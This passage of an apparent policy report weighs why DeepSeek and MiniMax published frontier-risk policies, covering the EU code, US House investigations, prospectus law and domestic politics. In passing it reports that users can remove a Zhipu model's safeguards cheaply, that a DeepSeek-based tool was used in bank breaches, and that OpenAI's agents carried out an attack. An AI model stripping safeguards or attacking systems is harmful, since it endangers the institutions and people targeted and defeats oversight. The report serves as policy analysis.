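DeepSeek and the code share four dangers and the same account of where they come from, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But DeepSeek may have drawn on the code indirectly, through Concordia, which could have adopted the European terms first. DeepSeek used a framework that Concordia had co-written, and Concordia had called its test of V4 Pro a "systemic risk assessment".

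DeepSeek left out parts of the European approach that would have given outsiders more power over the company. It also left out threats to fundamental rights, which are on the Commission's list of systemic risks in *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026).

DeepSeek's internal arrangements partly resemble those the EU code requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that signatories must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. DeepSeek's ethics committee provides oversight, and separate teams evaluate models and manage releases. It is unclear who at DeepSeek handles assurance, which means checking that the whole system works.

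DeepSeek could use the policy as a first draft for a regulator, but it would need more to comply with Article 55. The timing also fits poorly with an effort to comply, because the policy came four months after enforcement began. A request from Brussels in August could explain the delay, as could a wish to use terms that foreign readers recognise.

### Whether foreign customers asked for it

Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from government devices because of how it handled data, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. These early foreign restrictions had little to do with frontier risk.

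Many foreign businesses that use Chinese models also have no contract with the developer under which they could make demands. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, told congressional investigators they had never paid a Chinese developer. Both companies run model weights that they downloaded. Siemens is in a stronger position because it works with Alibaba's cloud business, but Alibaba has not published a risk policy.

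Customers may still want evidence to show their own governments. In July two committee chairmen asked DoorDash to list every Chinese model it used and every safety test it had run on them, according to 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI* (2026). A developer that publishes its tests saves such a customer some work. But no customer is known to have asked DeepSeek or MiniMax for a policy.

### What companies tell investors

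Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are the only start-ups in this comparison with a prospectus. In Hong Kong, directors may have to compensate investors who lose money because of a false statement in a prospectus, and those responsible can go to prison. False statements in speeches and internal memos seldom carry such risks.

The law makes a prospectus more reliable, but the warnings it requires are about harm to the business rather than harm the business could do to the public. Zhipu disclosed that the US government had put it on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. MiniMax disclosed a copyright lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery. Both described the Chinese rules on generative AI as conditions for doing business. None of these disclosures is a statement for or against regulation.

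Tang Jie's memo is almost the reverse of a prospectus. He set out a view of how society should govern frontier AI, not of whether investors might lose money. Both documents can be sincere, but neither can confirm the other. A prospectus that warns that stricter rules could raise costs shows that the company's lawyers expect such rules, but not whether its founder welcomes or dreads them.

Once listed, a company must promptly disclose information likely to move its share price, and knowingly spreading false information that leads people to trade is an offence. MiniMax's announcement that M4 could break encryption schemes might well have raised its share price, so the company had more to lose by inventing the result than DeepSeek, which has no listed shares, would have had. This supports the view that MiniMax was responding to something real, although the law does little to stop a company from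 describing a true result in dramatic terms.

MiniMax is also more exposed to foreign opinion. Its prospectus showed that more than 70% of its revenue came from outside mainland China, so it has a commercial reason to look responsible abroad.

### American pressure and the House report

On 29 April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives opened an investigation into Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. The committees published their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November.

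They compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on a Moonshot model, a fact that became public only when an outside developer noticed.

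Much of the report is about dependence on China, military use and distillation, but its safety argument is about hacking. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They add that users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cite reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions that autumn used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.

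The chairmen conclude that one can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in hacking. But Mythos Preview had come out five months before the finding, so their own example still implies a lag of about five months. They argue more convincingly that a lag offers little protection if the older model was already dangerous. CNAS likewise argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far behind they are.

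The committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, systematic tests of Chinese models and a ban on using those models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Trump administration was considering a milder step that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

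Chinese replies came mostly from officials and state media. In August, experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for Americans. People's Daily's *美企联名“说不”* (2026) cited a letter from nearly 200 American start-ups opposing restrictions on Chinese models. It also cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

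In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Mao was responding to the agencies' accusation; the House report came out two months later.

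The House report is unlikely to have prompted DeepSeek's policy, which came out 13 days later. DeepSeek would have needed longer than that to set up a committee and agree on a system of tiers, and it had commissioned Concordia's tests before the report appeared. The wider investigation is a more plausible influence, since it had named DeepSeek in April. The policy's defence of open weights also answers a common American criticism. But the policy would be a poor reply to the committees' main complaints, because it does not address distillation, military customers or dependence.

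### A reason to charge for the best models

A safety policy gives a company a respectable reason to sell access to a model it might once have given away. The House committees write that China's "monetization phase has begun" and point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In December 2025, by contrast, Stanford HAI had observed that Alibaba and DeepSeek had moved from licences that limited commercial use to ones that allowed almost any use, though it was unclear whether they could make money this way.

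Alibaba's closed models show that a company does not need a safety argument to keep weights private. The argument is more useful to DeepSeek, whose reputation depends on openness. But Liang told investors that publishing weights costs DeepSeek little revenue, which weakens the case that DeepSeek was looking for an excuse to keep them private. MiniMax gave up possible sales when it weakened M4's hacking skills and did not release its code-breaking model, MIM, to the public.

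Whether MiniMax publishes M4's weights on schedule will help show why it delayed them. Safety will be the better explanation if it does. If outside evaluators find the weights safe enough and MiniMax still does not publish them, a commercial motive will look much more likely.

### Why silence is often safer at home

Chinese regulators punish companies for politically unacceptable output rather than for frontier risks. A start-up with few compliance staff will therefore assign them to content first, and its public statements on *anquan* will tend to reflect that priority.

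Disagreeing with officials in public can have far worse consequences. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Days later the authorities halted what would have been the largest share offering in history, by Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Officials cited changes in regulation, but many executives concluded that the speech had contributed.

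An AI founder would contradict the foreign ministry by endorsing the American call for a slowdown, and would now contradict *Qiushi* by dismissing the danger. DeepSeek and MiniMax avoided both problems by limiting what they release but not promising to slow development.
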